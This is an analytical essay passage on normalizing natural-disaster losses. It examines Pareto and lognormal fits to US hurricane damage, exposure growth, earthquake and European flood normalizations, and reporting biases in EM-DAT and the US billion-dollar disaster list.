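Willoughby and colleagues fitted a Pareto tail to the 20 costliest of 275 storms between 1900 and 2022, and got an exponent *α* of 1.43. They used the ICAT series with later storms added and 2018 as the reference year. Pielke disputes the reliability of the ICAT series, and *Reply to Pielke (2025)* defends it. The smallest of the 20 losses was $31.1 billion, so a loss at least that large occurred about once every six years. The paper states that the 20 storms account for 64 percent of all the damage, but the share calculated from its dollar totals is 70 percent.

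The same paper puts the typical (geometric mean) loss of all 275 storms at about $1 billion, with a typical deviation of a factor of ten either way. These two values define a lognormal distribution, which makes it possible to compare the two curves with the record:

| Normalized loss (2018) of at least | Storms on record | Pareto tail, exponent 1.43 | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $31.1 billion | 20 | 20 | 18.6 |
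| $73.4 billion | 10 | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| $121 billion | 5 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| $243 billion | 1 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| $1 trillion | 0 | 0.14 | 0.37 |

The lognormal fits better between $73 billion and $121 billion, and the Pareto fits better for the very largest losses. There are too few storms to clearly rule out either. The lognormal gives the higher frequency for a $1 trillion loss. The Pareto has the heavier tail in theory, but these two curves don't cross until around $30 trillion, far more than any hurricane could destroy. An insurer who chooses a Pareto to be cautious may therefore get the lower estimate of how often extreme losses occur.

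Even the most efficient method of estimating the exponent from 20 losses has a standard error of about *α*/√20, or 0.3, so the 95 percent range runs from roughly 0.8 to 2.1. If the exponent were below 1, the average loss would be infinite. That is impossible because the property in a storm's path is finite, so a real tail must eventually fall faster than a power law.

### How exposure growth changes the frequency

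Suppose that all exposure grows by a factor *g* and that vulnerability and the storms stay the same. A storm that used to cost *X* now costs *gX*. It exceeds a fixed amount *x* whenever *X* exceeds *x*/*g*, so the new frequency of losses above *x* is the old frequency of losses above *x*/*g*. With a Pareto tail this is

(*x*/*g*)^(−*α*) / *x*^(−*α*) = *g*^*α*

times the old frequency of losses above *x*. With *α* = 1.43, doubling exposure makes such losses 2^1.43, or about 2.7, times as frequent. The range of uncertainty in the exponent gives anything from 1.7 to 4.2 times.

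On the fitted curve, a loss above $100 billion occurs about once every 33 years at 2018 exposure, an annual probability of 3 percent. If exposure doubled, it would occur about once every 12 years, an annual probability of 8 percent. Exposure would double in about ten years at the 7 percent annual growth that Verisk reports for insured property worldwide. An insurer whose capital doubled over the same period would be no worse off, because the once-in-33-years loss would also have doubled, to $200 billion.

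The rule applies only in the Pareto tail, so *x*/*g* must be at least $31 billion. It greatly overstates the effect at a lower threshold such as $1 billion, which about half of the 275 storms already exceed. Under the lognormal, doubling exposure raises the number of losses above $1 billion by only about a quarter, but raises the number above $100 billion by a factor of 2.0.

The increase in frequency also depends on where exposure grows. If exposure doubles because builders fill an empty stretch of coast with a copy of the existing one, each storm costs as much as before but twice as many storms do damage, so large losses become twice as frequent. The factor of 2.7 applies only if the new property stands in the path of the same storms as the old. Doubling exposure also may not double the loss. With the elasticity of 0.50 from one of the models by Geiger and colleagues, the loss would rise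 by 41 percent and the frequency of large losses by 64 percent.

### How normalization errors spread into the tail

An error in normalization has the same effect on the estimated frequency as a change in exposure. If every normalized loss is 30 percent too high, the estimated frequency of losses above a fixed amount is about 46 percent too high (1.3^1.43 = 1.46). If every loss is 30 percent too low, the estimated frequency is 40 percent too low.

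Leaving out building codes could easily cause an error of this kind. In the earlier example, a code cut the cost of a repeat from $10 billion to $6.4 billion, so the standard formula overstates the loss by 56 percent. If it did so for every storm in the record, the estimated frequency would be almost twice the true one.

Independent errors distort the estimated frequency much less, but they don't cancel completely. Smaller losses are more common than larger ones, so errors push more storms above any high threshold than below it. If each loss is typically off by a factor of 1.3 in either direction, with lognormal errors, the estimated frequency is about 7 percent too high.

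An old reference year also introduces an error. Mak, Bingham and Lu (2016), in *A regional compound Poisson process for hurricane and tropical storm damage*, fitted a model to losses normalized to 2005 and noted that its forecasts apply to 2005 conditions. Updates of the Pielke-Landsea method raised the normalized loss from the 1926 Miami hurricane by half between the reference years 2005 and 2018. If exposure along the whole coast grew by the same proportion, a 2005 forecast understates the 2018 frequency of very large losses by a factor of 1.8.

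Estimates with different reference years can appear to agree when they don't. In Willoughby's 2012 model, annual losses exceed $100 billion about three times a century, and the Pareto tail gives about the same rate for single storms. But Willoughby used 2005 dollars and exposure. Assuming the same 50% growth, his $100 billion corresponds to $150 billion in 2018, and the Pareto tail gives single-storm losses above that level only 1.7 times a century. Years with several costly storms explain some of this difference, but probably not all of it.

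### Predicting this century's losses from the last

One test of a fitted tail is whether it predicts later losses. Adjieteh and Brazauskas (2026), in *Quantile and Log-Quantile Least Squares for Robust-Efficient Fitting and Validation*, fitted five distributions to the costliest hurricanes of 1900–1999, as normalized by Muller and colleagues. There were 32 of them. The study then used each distribution to predict what share of the hurricanes in 2000–2022 would exceed four amounts. These are the results with population-based losses, in 2022 dollars:

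| Share of storms above | $50 billion | $100 billion | $150 billion | $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 37.2% | 12.9% | 5.5% | 2.7% |
| Log-logistic | 36.5% | 13.0% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| Log-Laplace | 37.2% | 15.1% | 8.9% | 6.2% |
| Log-Gumbel | 34.8% | 15.9% | 9.7% | 6.8% |
| Log-Cauchy | 38.1% | 17.9% | 13.2% | 11.0% |
| Simple share of the 1900–1999 storms | 40.6% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
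| Actual, 2000–2022 | 40.9% | 18.2% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

Adjieteh and Brazauskas judge the log-Laplace and log-Gumbel distributions the most effective. For very large losses, both behave like a Pareto distribution, and their fitted parameters correspond to an exponent of about 1.3. That is close to 1.43, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the two studies share many of their largest storms.

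The test can't reliably distinguish between the distributions because the actual shares correspond to only 9, 4, 2 and 1 storms out of 22. For losses above $200 billion, the lognormal predicts 0.6 storms and the log-Cauchy predicts 2.4, while one storm, Katrina, actually occurred. All five distributions also passed a goodness-of-fit test on the earlier storms, but the underlying theory typically needs at least 100 observations.

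The study concludes that the absence of a trend "seems reasonable" but that more thorough work may change this. It attributes the no-trend finding to Muller and colleagues, but they were describing the losses in the 2018 update. More importantly, the study predicts the loss from each storm but not the number of storms. The list has 32 storms in the first hundred years and 22 in the next 23. At the earlier rate, the log-Gumbel distribution would predict about 1.2 storms above $100 billion in 2000–2022, but there were four. Chance, fuller counting of flood damage and a change in the storms could each have contributed, and a test of the loss per storm can't distinguish between them.

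### Few storms, and one at the end of the curve

Normalization changes the size of the losses on record but adds no new ones. If a kind of disaster has never happened in 123 years, its annual probability could still be as high as 2.4 percent, or about once in 40 years, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

Data are even scarcer for a single state. Of the 122 storms between 1950 and 2005 that damaged only one state, 43 struck Florida and none struck Georgia. Mak and colleagues fill such gaps by assuming that neighbouring states have similar risks, and catastrophe models fill them with simulated storms. Either approach may be sensible, but the resulting estimate depends on the assumptions as well as the record.

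The estimated probability of the most extreme national losses depends heavily on the 1926 Miami hurricane. *Normalized hurricane damage in the continental United States 1900–2017* (Weinkle, Landsea and colleagues, 2018) puts that year's normalized damage at $244 billion, about $74 billion more than any other year's. Most of that figure comes from a single damage estimate made at the time. Muller and colleagues rank Katrina first instead, but *Normalized Continental US Tropical Cyclone Damage Estimates From 1900–2023* (Mooney, Muller and colleagues, 2026), which weights each county by the area affected, again places the Miami hurricane above Katrina.

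Even the choice between population and housing can change the estimated probability of an extreme loss. The Miami hurricane's normalized loss exceeds $200 billion with population but not with housing, so switching from population to housing lowers the simple share of 1900–1999 storms above that amount from 3 percent to zero.

A crude version of the Pareto fit shows how much a single storm can change the estimated tail. On logarithmic axes, a straight line from the 20th-costliest storm ($31.1 billion) to the costliest (Miami, at $243 billion) gives an exponent of 1.46, close to the published 1.43. Extending the line implies a $500 billion loss about once in 350 years. If the Miami figure were 30 percent lower, well within its uncertainty, the costliest storm would be the 1900 Galveston hurricane, at $172 billion, a figure even less certain than Miami's. The exponent would then rise to 1.75,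 and a $500 billion loss would be expected once in 800 years.

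## Earthquakes, floods and losses outside the United States

Two earthquakes account for 82 percent of normalized earthquake damage in the United States between 1900 and 2005. Normalized to 2005, damage from the 1906 San Francisco earthquake comes to $284 billion, and damage from the 1994 Northridge earthquake, in Los Angeles, comes to $87 billion. Damage from the other 78 earthquakes on the list totals $81 billion.

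These figures come from Vranes and Pielke (2009), in *Normalized Earthquake Damage and Fatalities in the United States*. They used the Pielke-Landsea method and set the vulnerability factor *R* to (1 − *m*)^*t*, where *t* is the number of years between the earthquake and the reference year and *m* is the share by which vulnerability falls each year. For the Alaska earthquake of 1964, the calculation without this factor is

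$540 million × 5.07 (prices) × 2.44 (real wealth per person) × 2.54 (population) = about $17 billion.

If vulnerability fell by 1 percent a year, the factor for 41 years is 0.66 and the loss is $11.2 billion. At 2 percent a year, the loss is $7.4 billion.

Vranes and Pielke chose these rates as illustrations, not from measurements, and thought any rate above 2 percent highly unlikely. The rate matters most for old earthquakes because the reduction compounds each year. A 2 percent rate lowers the normalized loss from the 1994 Northridge earthquake by 20 percent, to $70 billion, and the loss from the 1906 San Francisco earthquake by 86 percent, to $38 billion, which makes Northridge the costlier of the two.

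The base losses are also much less certain than those for hurricanes, because no single agency has recorded earthquake damage consistently. Across the 80 earthquakes, the highest published estimate exceeds the lowest by an average of 137 percent, and estimates differ more for the larger earthquakes. Estimates for Northridge range from $16.5 billion to $78.2 billion, and Vranes and Pielke used the midpoint.

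A later update shows how much such choices affect the ranking. *Normalized US Earthquake Damage* (Pielke 2014) puts San Francisco at $345 billion for 2014, an increase of 22 percent in nine years. Alaska rises from $17 billion to $39 billion, more than growth alone can explain, and takes second place from Northridge. One of the disaster databases gives $1.02 billion for Alaska, a figure that Vranes and Pielke had rejected in favour of $540 million. Scaling the earlier $17 billion to the higher figure and adding 22 percent gives almost exactly $39 billion. The same database has the $16.5 billion estimate for Northridge, which would explain why that earthquake dropped.

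### San Francisco in 1906

For San Francisco, Vranes and Pielke used a base loss of $524 million and tried three areas for measuring population growth:

| Area | Population growth | Constant vulnerability | Falling 1% a year | Falling 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco County | 1.91 | $68 billion | $25 billion | $9 billion |
| Metropolitan area (six counties) | 8.02 | $284 billion | $105 billion | $38 billion |
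| All 18 damaged counties | 9.28 | $328 billion | $121 billion | $44 billion |

Other estimates of the damage in 1906 range from $350 million to $1 billion. With these included, the normalized losses range from $6 billion to $626 billion.

Vranes and Pielke consider the 18 counties the most realistic choice, since places that were nearly empty in 1906 would now suffer heavy damage. But the $524 million counts only buildings in the city of San Francisco. Multiplying it by the growth of 18 counties creates the same problem as with the Galveston hurricane of 1900, where using one list of counties meant applying Houston's growth to an island's losses. Using San Francisco County alone matches the area covered by the base loss, but leaves out the destruction in Santa Rosa and everything built around the bay since then.

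For the centenary in 2006, researchers modeled the 1906 earthquake again in several studies that can be compared with these figures. Kircher (2008), in *When the Big One Strikes Again*, describes the most detailed public one. His team applied the US Geological Survey's reconstruction of the 1906 ground motion to the buildings of 19 counties. Insurance Journal's *California Earthquake* (2008) reports that the team inventoried buildings by census tract, an area of a few thousand people, and used HAZUS, a loss model from the National Institute of Building Sciences. The team estimated $94–122 billion in damage to buildings, or about $150 billion with fire, utilities and transport.

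Commercial modellers produced higher estimates. Claims Journal (2006) reported an estimate of at least $260 billion from Risk Management Solutions (RMS). According to PropertyCasualty360's *Could Insurers Survive Another Big One* (2006), Swiss Re estimated over $200 billion and AIR Worldwide over $300 billion. Modelled losses for a repeat of the same earthquake, published within about two years of each other, differ by a factor of two. The normalized figure with constant vulnerability is near the top of their range, and the figure with a 1 percent reduction is below all of them.

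Kircher also reports that the replacement value of the region's buildings is about 500 times what it was in 1906. Multiplying $524 million by 500 gives $262 billion, close to the normalized $284 billion, so the two methods imply broadly similar growth in exposure. The gap between their loss estimates comes mainly from how much of that exposure the earthquake would destroy. The normalized loss is 19 percent of the region's roughly $1.5 trillion of buildings and contents, while Kircher's $94–122 billion is 6–8 percent.

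### Why scaling works poorly for this earthquake

After the 1906 earthquake, broken water pipes hampered San Francisco's firefighters, and the city burned for three days. RMS attributes 80 percent of the 1906 losses to fire, but in its re-run of the earthquake, fire causes less than 15 percent of the insured property losses.

A normalized loss keeps the 1906 split between fire and shaking damage. Another fire that destroys the centre of the city accounts for 80 percent of the $284 billion, or $227 billion, and shaking accounts for only $57 billion. Kircher's estimate of $94–122 billion is far higher, probably because the base loss omits shaking damage outside the city. Simple scaling therefore seems to overstate the fire loss and understate the shaking loss, and the two errors partly cancel in the total.

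Even the 80 percent is doubtful. An older estimate, which Vranes and Pielke cite, puts the damage from shaking at just $24 million, or 5 percent. Nobody can now tell how many of the burnt buildings the earthquake had already ruined. Munich Re's *The 1906 earthquake and Hurricane Katrina* (2006) adds that fire insurance was far more common than earthquake insurance, so owners had an incentive to blame the fire.

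Fire also makes it hard to give an average loss for a repeat of the earthquake, much as the levees do for New Orleans. Munich Re's *120 years after the great quake* puts the insured loss at around $30 billion if few fires break out and at more than $100 billion if there are several major ones. The insured loss depends heavily on whether fire or shaking destroys the houses, because standard Californian home policies cover fire after an earthquake, while less than 15 percent of homeowners have insurance against the shaking itself.

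Losses also depend on the ground, because loose, wet soil can amplify shaking or lose its strength altogether. In 1906 about a sixth of San Francisco's population lived on land reclaimed from the bay. County population figures don't record the ground under new houses. If, for example, buildings on reclaimed land lose three times as much as others, and their share of the total value has fallen from a sixth to a twentieth, the average loss rate drops by 17 percent, even with every building as fragile as before. New building on soft ground would raise the rate.

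Seismic codes are hard to represent with a yearly percentage because they mostly affect new buildings. An unreinforced brick building from 1920 is no stronger today unless someone has retrofitted it. A region with strict codes can still lose heavily if enough of these buildings remain. According to Claims Journal (2008), the Kircher team found that collapses of old concrete, unreinforced masonry and similar buildings cause more than half of the deaths.

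Modeled estimates of the loss from a repeat also vary. AIR Worldwide put the insured loss at almost $80 billion in 2006. Verisk's *Top 10 Historical Earthquakes in the US* gives $71 billion, using AIR's updated model and 2017 exposure. Property values in the region rose between the two estimates, so the decrease must come from changes to the model or in how many owners have earthquake insurance. Munich Re estimates that the value of the Bay Area's buildings has grown by a factor of two to three since 2006 and considers a direct loss of $200 billion or more realistic. Its starting figure of $90–120 billion would grow to $180–360 billion at that rate, so $200 billion is a cautious estimate.

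### Counting deaths

Vranes and Pielke scaled deaths in the same way but left out prices and wealth:

normalized deaths = original deaths × *P* × (1 − *m*)^*t*

About 3,000 people died in 1906. Adjusted for the metropolitan area's population growth, that toll becomes 24,000 if vulnerability stayed constant, 8,900 if it fell by 1 percent a year and 3,300 if it fell by 2 percent a year. These estimates depend on the original death count as much as normalized damage depends on the base loss. The databases gave 700 or 2,000 deaths until researchers in the 1980s found evidence of more than 3,000.

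Kircher's re-run gives 800 to 3,400 deaths, depending mainly on the time of day. The scaled death toll falls within this range only at the 2 percent rate. The 1 percent rate fits property losses better, giving $105–121 billion compared with Kircher's $94–122 billion. Vranes and Pielke suggest that earthquake policy has been better at saving lives than at preventing damage.

This is plausible, since building codes aim first to stop buildings from collapsing on people, and a building can stay standing and still need replacing. But the comparison is weak evidence for it, because the modelled deaths come from collapsing buildings, while the 1906 count includes people who died in the fire. Some of the apparent progress in saving lives may appear only because the model doesn't include another great fire.

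### European floods since 1870

Terrain confines floods more than it does earthquakes or hurricanes, so county-wide growth is a poor guide to flood exposure. A town can triple in size on a hill while the meadows by the river stay empty. Paprotny, Sebastian and colleagues (2017), in *Trends in European flood risk over the past 150 years*, therefore measured growth inside the area that each flood could have reached.

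One study compiled 1,564 damaging floods in 37 European countries and territories between 1870 and 2016. It also reconstructed population, economic output and wealth back to 1870 on a grid of 100-metre squares. For each flood, it took the affected regions and kept only the land within the 100-year flood zone, where flooding has at least a 1 percent chance of occurring each year. It then scaled the reported losses by the growth in wealth, or in GDP, within that zone from the year of the flood to 2011.

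The North Sea flood of 1953 killed 1,835 people in the Netherlands and caused €4.8 billion of damage in 2011 prices. By 2011, the population of the flood zone had grown by 60 percent and its wealth by 636 percent. Adjusted for this growth, the toll is about 2,930 deaths and €35.5 billion. As with Katrina, this assumes that the sea would break through again, although the Dutch have since built some of the strongest flood defences in the world.

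Paprotny and colleagues calculated the yearly change in losses, deaths and people affected from each of five start years to 2016. The table shows the results in percent per year. Losses are scaled by wealth, and asterisks mark statistically significant trends.

| Start year | Losses adjusted for inflation | Normalized losses | Normalized losses with gaps filled | Normalized deaths | Normalized people affected |
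|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | +3.0* | +1.5* | +0.2 | −1.1* | +1.1* |
| 1900 | +2.8* | +1.0 | +0.2 | −1.4* | +1.2* |
| 1930 | +2.4* | −0.1 | −0.5 | −1.8* | +1.1 |
| 1950 | +1.3 | −2.6* | −2.3* | −4.6* | +0.8 |
| 1970 | +1.3 | −1.6 | −1.2 | −1.9 | +0.9 |

Losses rose 3 percent a year, or about 80-fold over the full period. Normalization reduces this to about a ninefold rise, and filling gaps in the record reduces it further to a rise of about a third, which could be due to chance. Deaths fell regardless of the starting year, while the number of people affected rose. Both trends are possible because better warnings, rescue services and sturdier houses can save lives without keeping the water out.

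The trend in normalized losses depends on the start year. Losses rise significantly in the series that starts in 1870, but the trend since 1950 is a decline of more than 80 percent by 2016. The 1953 flood probably explains much of this difference, because it caused an enormous loss near the start of the shorter series. When the series starts in 1970, after the flood, the decline is no longer significant. The result also depends on whether losses are normalized by wealth or GDP. With GDP, the decline since 1950 is 1.8 percent a year before gap-filling and is not significant.

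### Filling the gaps

Paprotny and colleagues had death tolls for 99 percent of the floods but financial losses for only 36 percent. To estimate the missing losses, they expressed each known figure as a share of what was at risk, such as damage divided by the wealth in the flood zone. They then fitted copulas, functions that describe how closely two quantities rise and fall together, whatever the distribution of each. For each flood with a missing loss, they picked the known quantity most closely related to financial loss and drew 10,000 possible values, consistent with that quantity, for the loss as a share of wealth. They multiplied the average of these values by the wealth in the zone to get the estimate.

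Filling the gaps lowers the long-run trend because old floods lack financial figures more often than recent ones. The procedure may lower it too much. Deaths are often the only figure available for an old flood, and floods now kill far fewer people for a given amount of damage than they used to. If the relation between deaths and losses was fitted to old and recent floods together, as it appears to have been, it will overestimate the damage from nineteenth-century floods with high death tolls. This would hide part of any real increase in losses.

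Some small floods are missing from the record altogether. When Paprotny and colleagues sorted the floods into five groups by severity, the number in the most severe group rose by 0.3 percent a year, while the number in the mildest rose by 2 percent. They took this as a sign that earlier sources had left out small floods. After 1990 there were 2.29 of the mildest floods for every one of the most severe. They assumed that the same ratio had always applied, so an earlier period with 20 of the most severe floods should have had about 46 of the mildest. If the record had only 10, they would multiply the losses from those 10 by 4.6. They corrected the three middle groups in the same way.

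After this correction, most of the increase in the number of floods disappears, and financial losses decline over the whole period. The correction is reasonable in direction, but it assumes that the true ratio of small to large floods has not changed. Better drainage and low dikes, for example, should prevent small floods more often than large ones, so there would have been more small floods per large one in the past than the correction allows.

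Checks on England and Poland gave mixed results, so the overall European decline is not a reliable guide to flood losses in every country. In England, the number of people affected between 1946 and 2016 fell by 2 percent a year when estimated from the general flood zones and by 3.5 percent when estimated from maps of the areas flooded. In Poland, losses rose even after normalization. Official figures for 1947–2006, scaled by national GDP, increased by 1.9 percent a year, and the study's own gap-filled figures increased by 2.8 percent.

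Losses can stay flat or fall even when the hazard grows. A reconstruction of past weather shows extreme rainfall increasing by 0.7–1.2 percent a year across Europe since 1870. Paprotny and colleagues suggest that falling vulnerability may have offset a growing hazard, but they caution that the match could be a coincidence, given the quality of the data.

### Losses as a share of GDP

Nobody has a wealth map and a damage footprint for every disaster in a long global record. A simpler method divides each year's losses by that year's GDP. Pielke's *Climate Change Presses On* does this with loss figures from Munich Re, a reinsurer that considers its records reliable since 1990. Weather disasters cost $212 billion in 2025, or about 0.18 percent of world GDP. The average since 1990 is 0.22 percent, and a straight line fitted to the series falls from about 0.25 percent to 0.20 percent.

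A single below-average year is not very informative, because a few years with very large losses raise the average, so most years fall below it. The downward trend is more informative, but Pielke himself does not expect it to predict future losses.

The ratio accounts for growth in exposure only if exposure in the path of disasters grows as fast as the world economy. Suppose that a country with regular storms has an economy of $40 billion and loses 1 percent of it to them each year, while a country without storms has an economy of $60 billion. Together they lose 0.40 percent of their GDP. If the first economy then grows by 20 percent and the second doubles, the combined share falls to 0.29 percent, even though the first country still loses 1 percent of its GDP each year. The share would rise if the economies of exposed coasts grew faster than the world economy.

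The 1906 San Francisco earthquake shows the size of this effect. Vranes and Pielke cite an estimate that it cost 1.3–1.8 percent of the country's annual output. The same share of 2005 output would be $163–225 billion. They attribute the difference from their own estimate of $284 billion to local growth, because the San Francisco area's population grew more than eightfold while the country's grew only 3.5-fold.

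That explanation is incomplete. Local growth alone should make the normalized loss 2.3 times the GDP-based one, or up to about $520 billion. The normalized loss is lower because the calculation uses growth in national wealth by a factor of about 240 since 1906, while output grew by a factor of about 450. Most of this difference in growth probably comes from the assumption that wealth grew 3 percent a year before 1925, which Vranes and Pielke took from the hurricane studies. The difference is further evidence that 3 percent is too low. A higher rate would raise the normalized loss for San Francisco, which is already near the top of the range of re-runs.

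### Actual loss divided by potential loss

Neumayer and Barthel, in *Normalizing economic loss from natural disasters*, propose a different ratio, which divides the damage by the total wealth of the affected area. This ratio needs no reference year, because both the damage and the wealth are values for the year of the disaster. Paprotny and colleagues use a similar ratio as a step in filling gaps in their data.

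Unlike ordinary normalization, the ratio treats rich and poor places alike. A flood that destroys a tenth of a village worth $10 million causes a loss of $1 million and has a ratio of 10 percent. A flood that destroys a hundredth of a city worth $100 billion causes a loss of $1 billion but has a ratio of only 1 percent. The city flood therefore dominates any trend in normalized losses, even though the village flood counts for ten times as much in a total of ratios. If better reporting adds many small village floods to the later years, the yearly total of ratios will rise sharply while the normalized dollar total hardly changes.

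Dividing a disaster's loss by the wealth in the affected area at the time requires no assumption about later growth, but it does require good estimates of that wealth and area. Doubling the assumed area can halve the ratio. If the same size of circle is used for every disaster, an event 40 kilometres across may seem more intense than one 20 kilometres across when it was only larger.

### Comparing perils and regions

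The records differ in what they count and where they measure growth. The table's results for floods, European windstorms and Australia come from Paprotny and colleagues, who took several of them from earlier studies.

| Losses | Years | Growth measured by | Trend after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US earthquakes | 1900–2005 | Local population, national wealth | None apparent without the two largest |
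| European floods | 1950–2016 | Wealth in each flood zone | Down 2.6% a year |
| Polish floods | 1947–2006 | National GDP | Up 1.9% a year |
| US floods | 1932–1997 | Tangible wealth | Down 0.5% a year, not significant |
| Spanish floods, insured | 1971–2008 | National figures | Not significant |
| European windstorms | 1970–2008 | National figures | Not significant |
| Australian weather disasters, insured | 1967–2006 | Value of dwellings | None found |
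| World weather disasters | 1990–2025 | World GDP | Down from 0.25% to 0.20% of GDP |

Paprotny and colleagues describe their results as consistent with the earlier studies. This is a useful check for European floods, since the studies cover many of the same events. The flat Australian series is little evidence that the flat European one is right, because river floods in Poland and cyclones in Queensland have different causes, and the people exposed to them have different defences.

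A statistically insignificant result is also compatible with a wide range of trends. The US flood losses fell by 0.49 percent a year, or more than a quarter over 65 years, but the data are too erratic to distinguish that decline from no change. An increase of similar size would be equally hard to detect.

Insured losses are useful for comparisons of this kind because insurers know what they paid, while uninsured losses have to be estimated. But scaling up an old insured loss assumes that the same share of the damage would be insured today. In 1906 insurers paid about $180 million, roughly a third of the damage. Multiplying this by the same factors as the total loss gives $97 billion for 2005, compared with $50–80 billion in the RMS re-run. The scaled figure is higher partly because insurers paid for a fire in 1906, whereas shaking would do most of the damage in the re-run.

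Earthquakes could in principle test the normalization method, because the climate does not drive them. If normalized earthquake losses rose steadily over a century, the likely cause would be an error in the adjustment or in the damage reports. Vranes and Pielke find no apparent trend once they remove the San Francisco and Northridge earthquakes, but this leaves only 18 percent of the damage. They also check the method by comparing damage with earthquake magnitude. The correlation is 0.12 after adjusting for inflation alone and 0.25 after normalization. With 80 earthquakes, either figure could be off by about 0.2, so the improvement may be due to chance.

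## Missing reports and fixed thresholds in disaster records

EM-DAT, a global database that the United Nations and many researchers use, recorded 711 disasters in the 1970s and 3,536 in 2000–2009. Our World in Data's *Is the number of natural disasters increasing?*, which Big Think republished, treats the figures as valid counts of reported disasters but describes a fivefold rise in actual disasters as unlikely.

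A count of disasters can rise without any change in the hazard if people report more events, if they count each event's damage more fully, or if growing exposure pushes more events over a fixed loss threshold. For example, the same ten storms might strike a country every decade, costing $0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1.2, 2 and 5 billion in constant dollars. At first, officials hear only of the six that cost more than $500 million. The table adds one change at a time.

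| Situation | Storms recorded | Storms over $1 billion | Recorded damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decade | 6 | 3 | $10.3 billion |
| Officials now record all ten storms | 10 | 3 | $11.3 billion |
| They also start counting flood damage, which adds half to each loss | 10 | 5 | $17.0 billion |
| Exposure also doubles | 10 | 7 | $33.9 billion |

Normalization corrects only for the last change, the doubling of exposure. Scaling the first decade's $10.3 billion to the doubled exposure gives $20.6 billion, far below the later figure of $33.9 billion. A researcher could easily mistake the difference for evidence of worse storms.

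Better reporting raises the number of recorded storms by two thirds but the recorded damage by only a tenth, because the missing storms were small. The average loss per recorded storm therefore falls from $1.7 billion to $1.1 billion. The same gap in the record can create a false upward trend in the number of storms and a false downward trend in the average loss.

### Reporting in EM-DAT

A research centre at the University of Louvain in Belgium set up the EM-DAT disaster database in 1988. By August 2024 the database had records of over 26,700 disasters since 1900, according to Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues in *EM-DAT* (2025). An event qualifies if it kills at least 10 people, affects at least 100, or leads to a state of emergency or a call for international help. Because these thresholds are fixed, population growth alone can make an event qualify. For example, if a village has doubled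 in size since 1960, a flood that affected 60 people then would affect about 120 now and be included.

For the early decades, EM-DAT's staff relied on a few printed sources, mainly the records of a US foreign disaster agency founded in 1964. They now routinely check news agencies, aid organizations and reinsurers' reports. EM-DAT's *Specific Biases* attributes the dominant trend in disaster counts to better technology and new institutions, and strongly recommends leaving out data from before 2000 when studying trends.

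*Incompleteness of natural disaster data* (2024) estimates how much is missing by comparing the numbers of small and large disasters. For the 1950s, EM-DAT lists about as many floods and landslides that killed 10–99 people as ones that killed 100–999, which is implausible because small disasters are normally much more common. In the data for 2000–2019, the number of floods and landslides with at least *F* deaths is roughly proportional to *F*^(−0.96), so the 10–99 group is about nine times as large as the 100–999 group. At that ratio, a decade with 40 disasters in the 100–999 group should have about 365 in the 10–99 group.

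The study concludes that the true number of fatal disasters has been fairly constant since the mid-twentieth century, apart from a temporary rise in weather disasters between 1980 and 2000. This is good evidence that reporting explains most of the recorded increase, but it can't exclude a moderate real one. The study also finds that warnings and rescue work have recently reduced the number of high-death disasters relative to low-death ones. Applying the recent ratio to the early record therefore probably overstates how many small disasters are missing from it. With an exponent of −0.8, for example, the 40 large disasters would imply about 250 small ones instead of 365.

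Even the recent record has large gaps. The study estimates that EM-DAT covered 92 percent of fatal earthquakes and similar disasters in 2000–2019, but only 39 percent of fatal storms and other meteorological disasters and 16 percent of fatal floods and landslides. Many of the missing events killed fewer than ten people and did not meet EM-DAT's entry criteria.

More complete counting also affects recent years. Pielke noticed that EM-DAT's figures for 2022 had changed without any announcement. Its staff told him that they had added a study of excess deaths from heat in Europe that year, meaning deaths above the normal number for the season. Researchers have produced such estimates for some earlier heatwaves but not for most, so 2022 now looks worse than earlier years. Trends in economic damage are even less reliable, since only about 20 percent of EM-DAT's entries include a damage figure.

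### Small US hurricanes before 1940

In the US hurricane record, Willoughby and colleagues count an average of 5.75 damaging storms per five years before 1940 and 13.47 since. The early decades included some quiet years, but most of the shortfall is in storms with normalized losses below about $1 billion, which suggests that incomplete reporting is the main cause of the lower count.

A trend line through the losses from individual storms falls by about 1 percent a year. Willoughby and colleagues call this decline spurious, because the many small storms in the later record pull the line down. Adding up the losses for each five-year period largely avoids the problem, since most of the storms missing from the earlier record would have contributed a tenth, a hundredth or even less of a period's total.

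In their 2018 update, Weinkle and colleagues instead filled the gaps by giving each of the 39 storms without a damage report the median loss of similar storms. As a result, 20 of them have exactly the same normalized loss, $287 million. The 39 storms make up a fifth of the list but add only about $33 billion, under 2 percent of the total. The medians probably understate their combined loss, because a few costly storms raise the average loss well above the median.

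### The US billion-dollar disaster list

In the late 1990s the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) began publishing a list of weather disasters that had each cost the country at least $1 billion. The Trump administration halted the updates in May 2025. Freedman (2026) reports in *Private sector revives the climate disaster database Trump tried to squash* that the nonprofit Climate Central then hired Adam Smith, the scientist who had produced the list at NOAA. Climate Central has maintained the list since July 2025 using effectively the same method.

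*US billion-dollar weather and climate disasters are occurring more frequently* gives the averages through 2025:

| Period | Disasters per year |
|---|---|
| 1980–89 | 3.3 |
| 1990–99 | 5.7 |
| 2000–09 | 6.7 |
| 2010–19 | 13.1 |
| 2020–25 | 23.0 |

These averages add up to 426 disasters. There were 23 in 2025, which cost $115 billion, and only 2023 and 2024 had more disasters. Climate Central's *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* puts the total at 453 by September 2026, with a combined cost of over $3.2 trillion.

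Climate Central adjusts past costs with the Consumer Price Index, so a 1980 disaster qualifies for its list of billion-dollar disasters if it cost roughly $250 million at the time. Older events join the list as inflation lifts their cost past $1 billion, according to Climate Central's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The adjustment keeps the threshold constant in real terms, but it doesn't account for growth in exposure.

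Exposure growth could explain the early part of the increase. US real GDP, a rough measure of exposure, was nearly twice as high in the 2000s as in the 1980s, and the yearly count doubled. Under the Pareto rule for crossing a fixed threshold, an exponent of about 1.1 would be enough for exposure growth alone to double the count.

The later increases are harder to explain this way. Real GDP was only about 20 percent higher in the 2010s than in the 2000s, yet the count nearly doubled again. From the 2010s to 2020–25, GDP grew by another 20 percent and the count by 76 percent. Exposure growth alone would explain these increases only if the exponent were above 3, compared with 1.43 for the costliest hurricanes.

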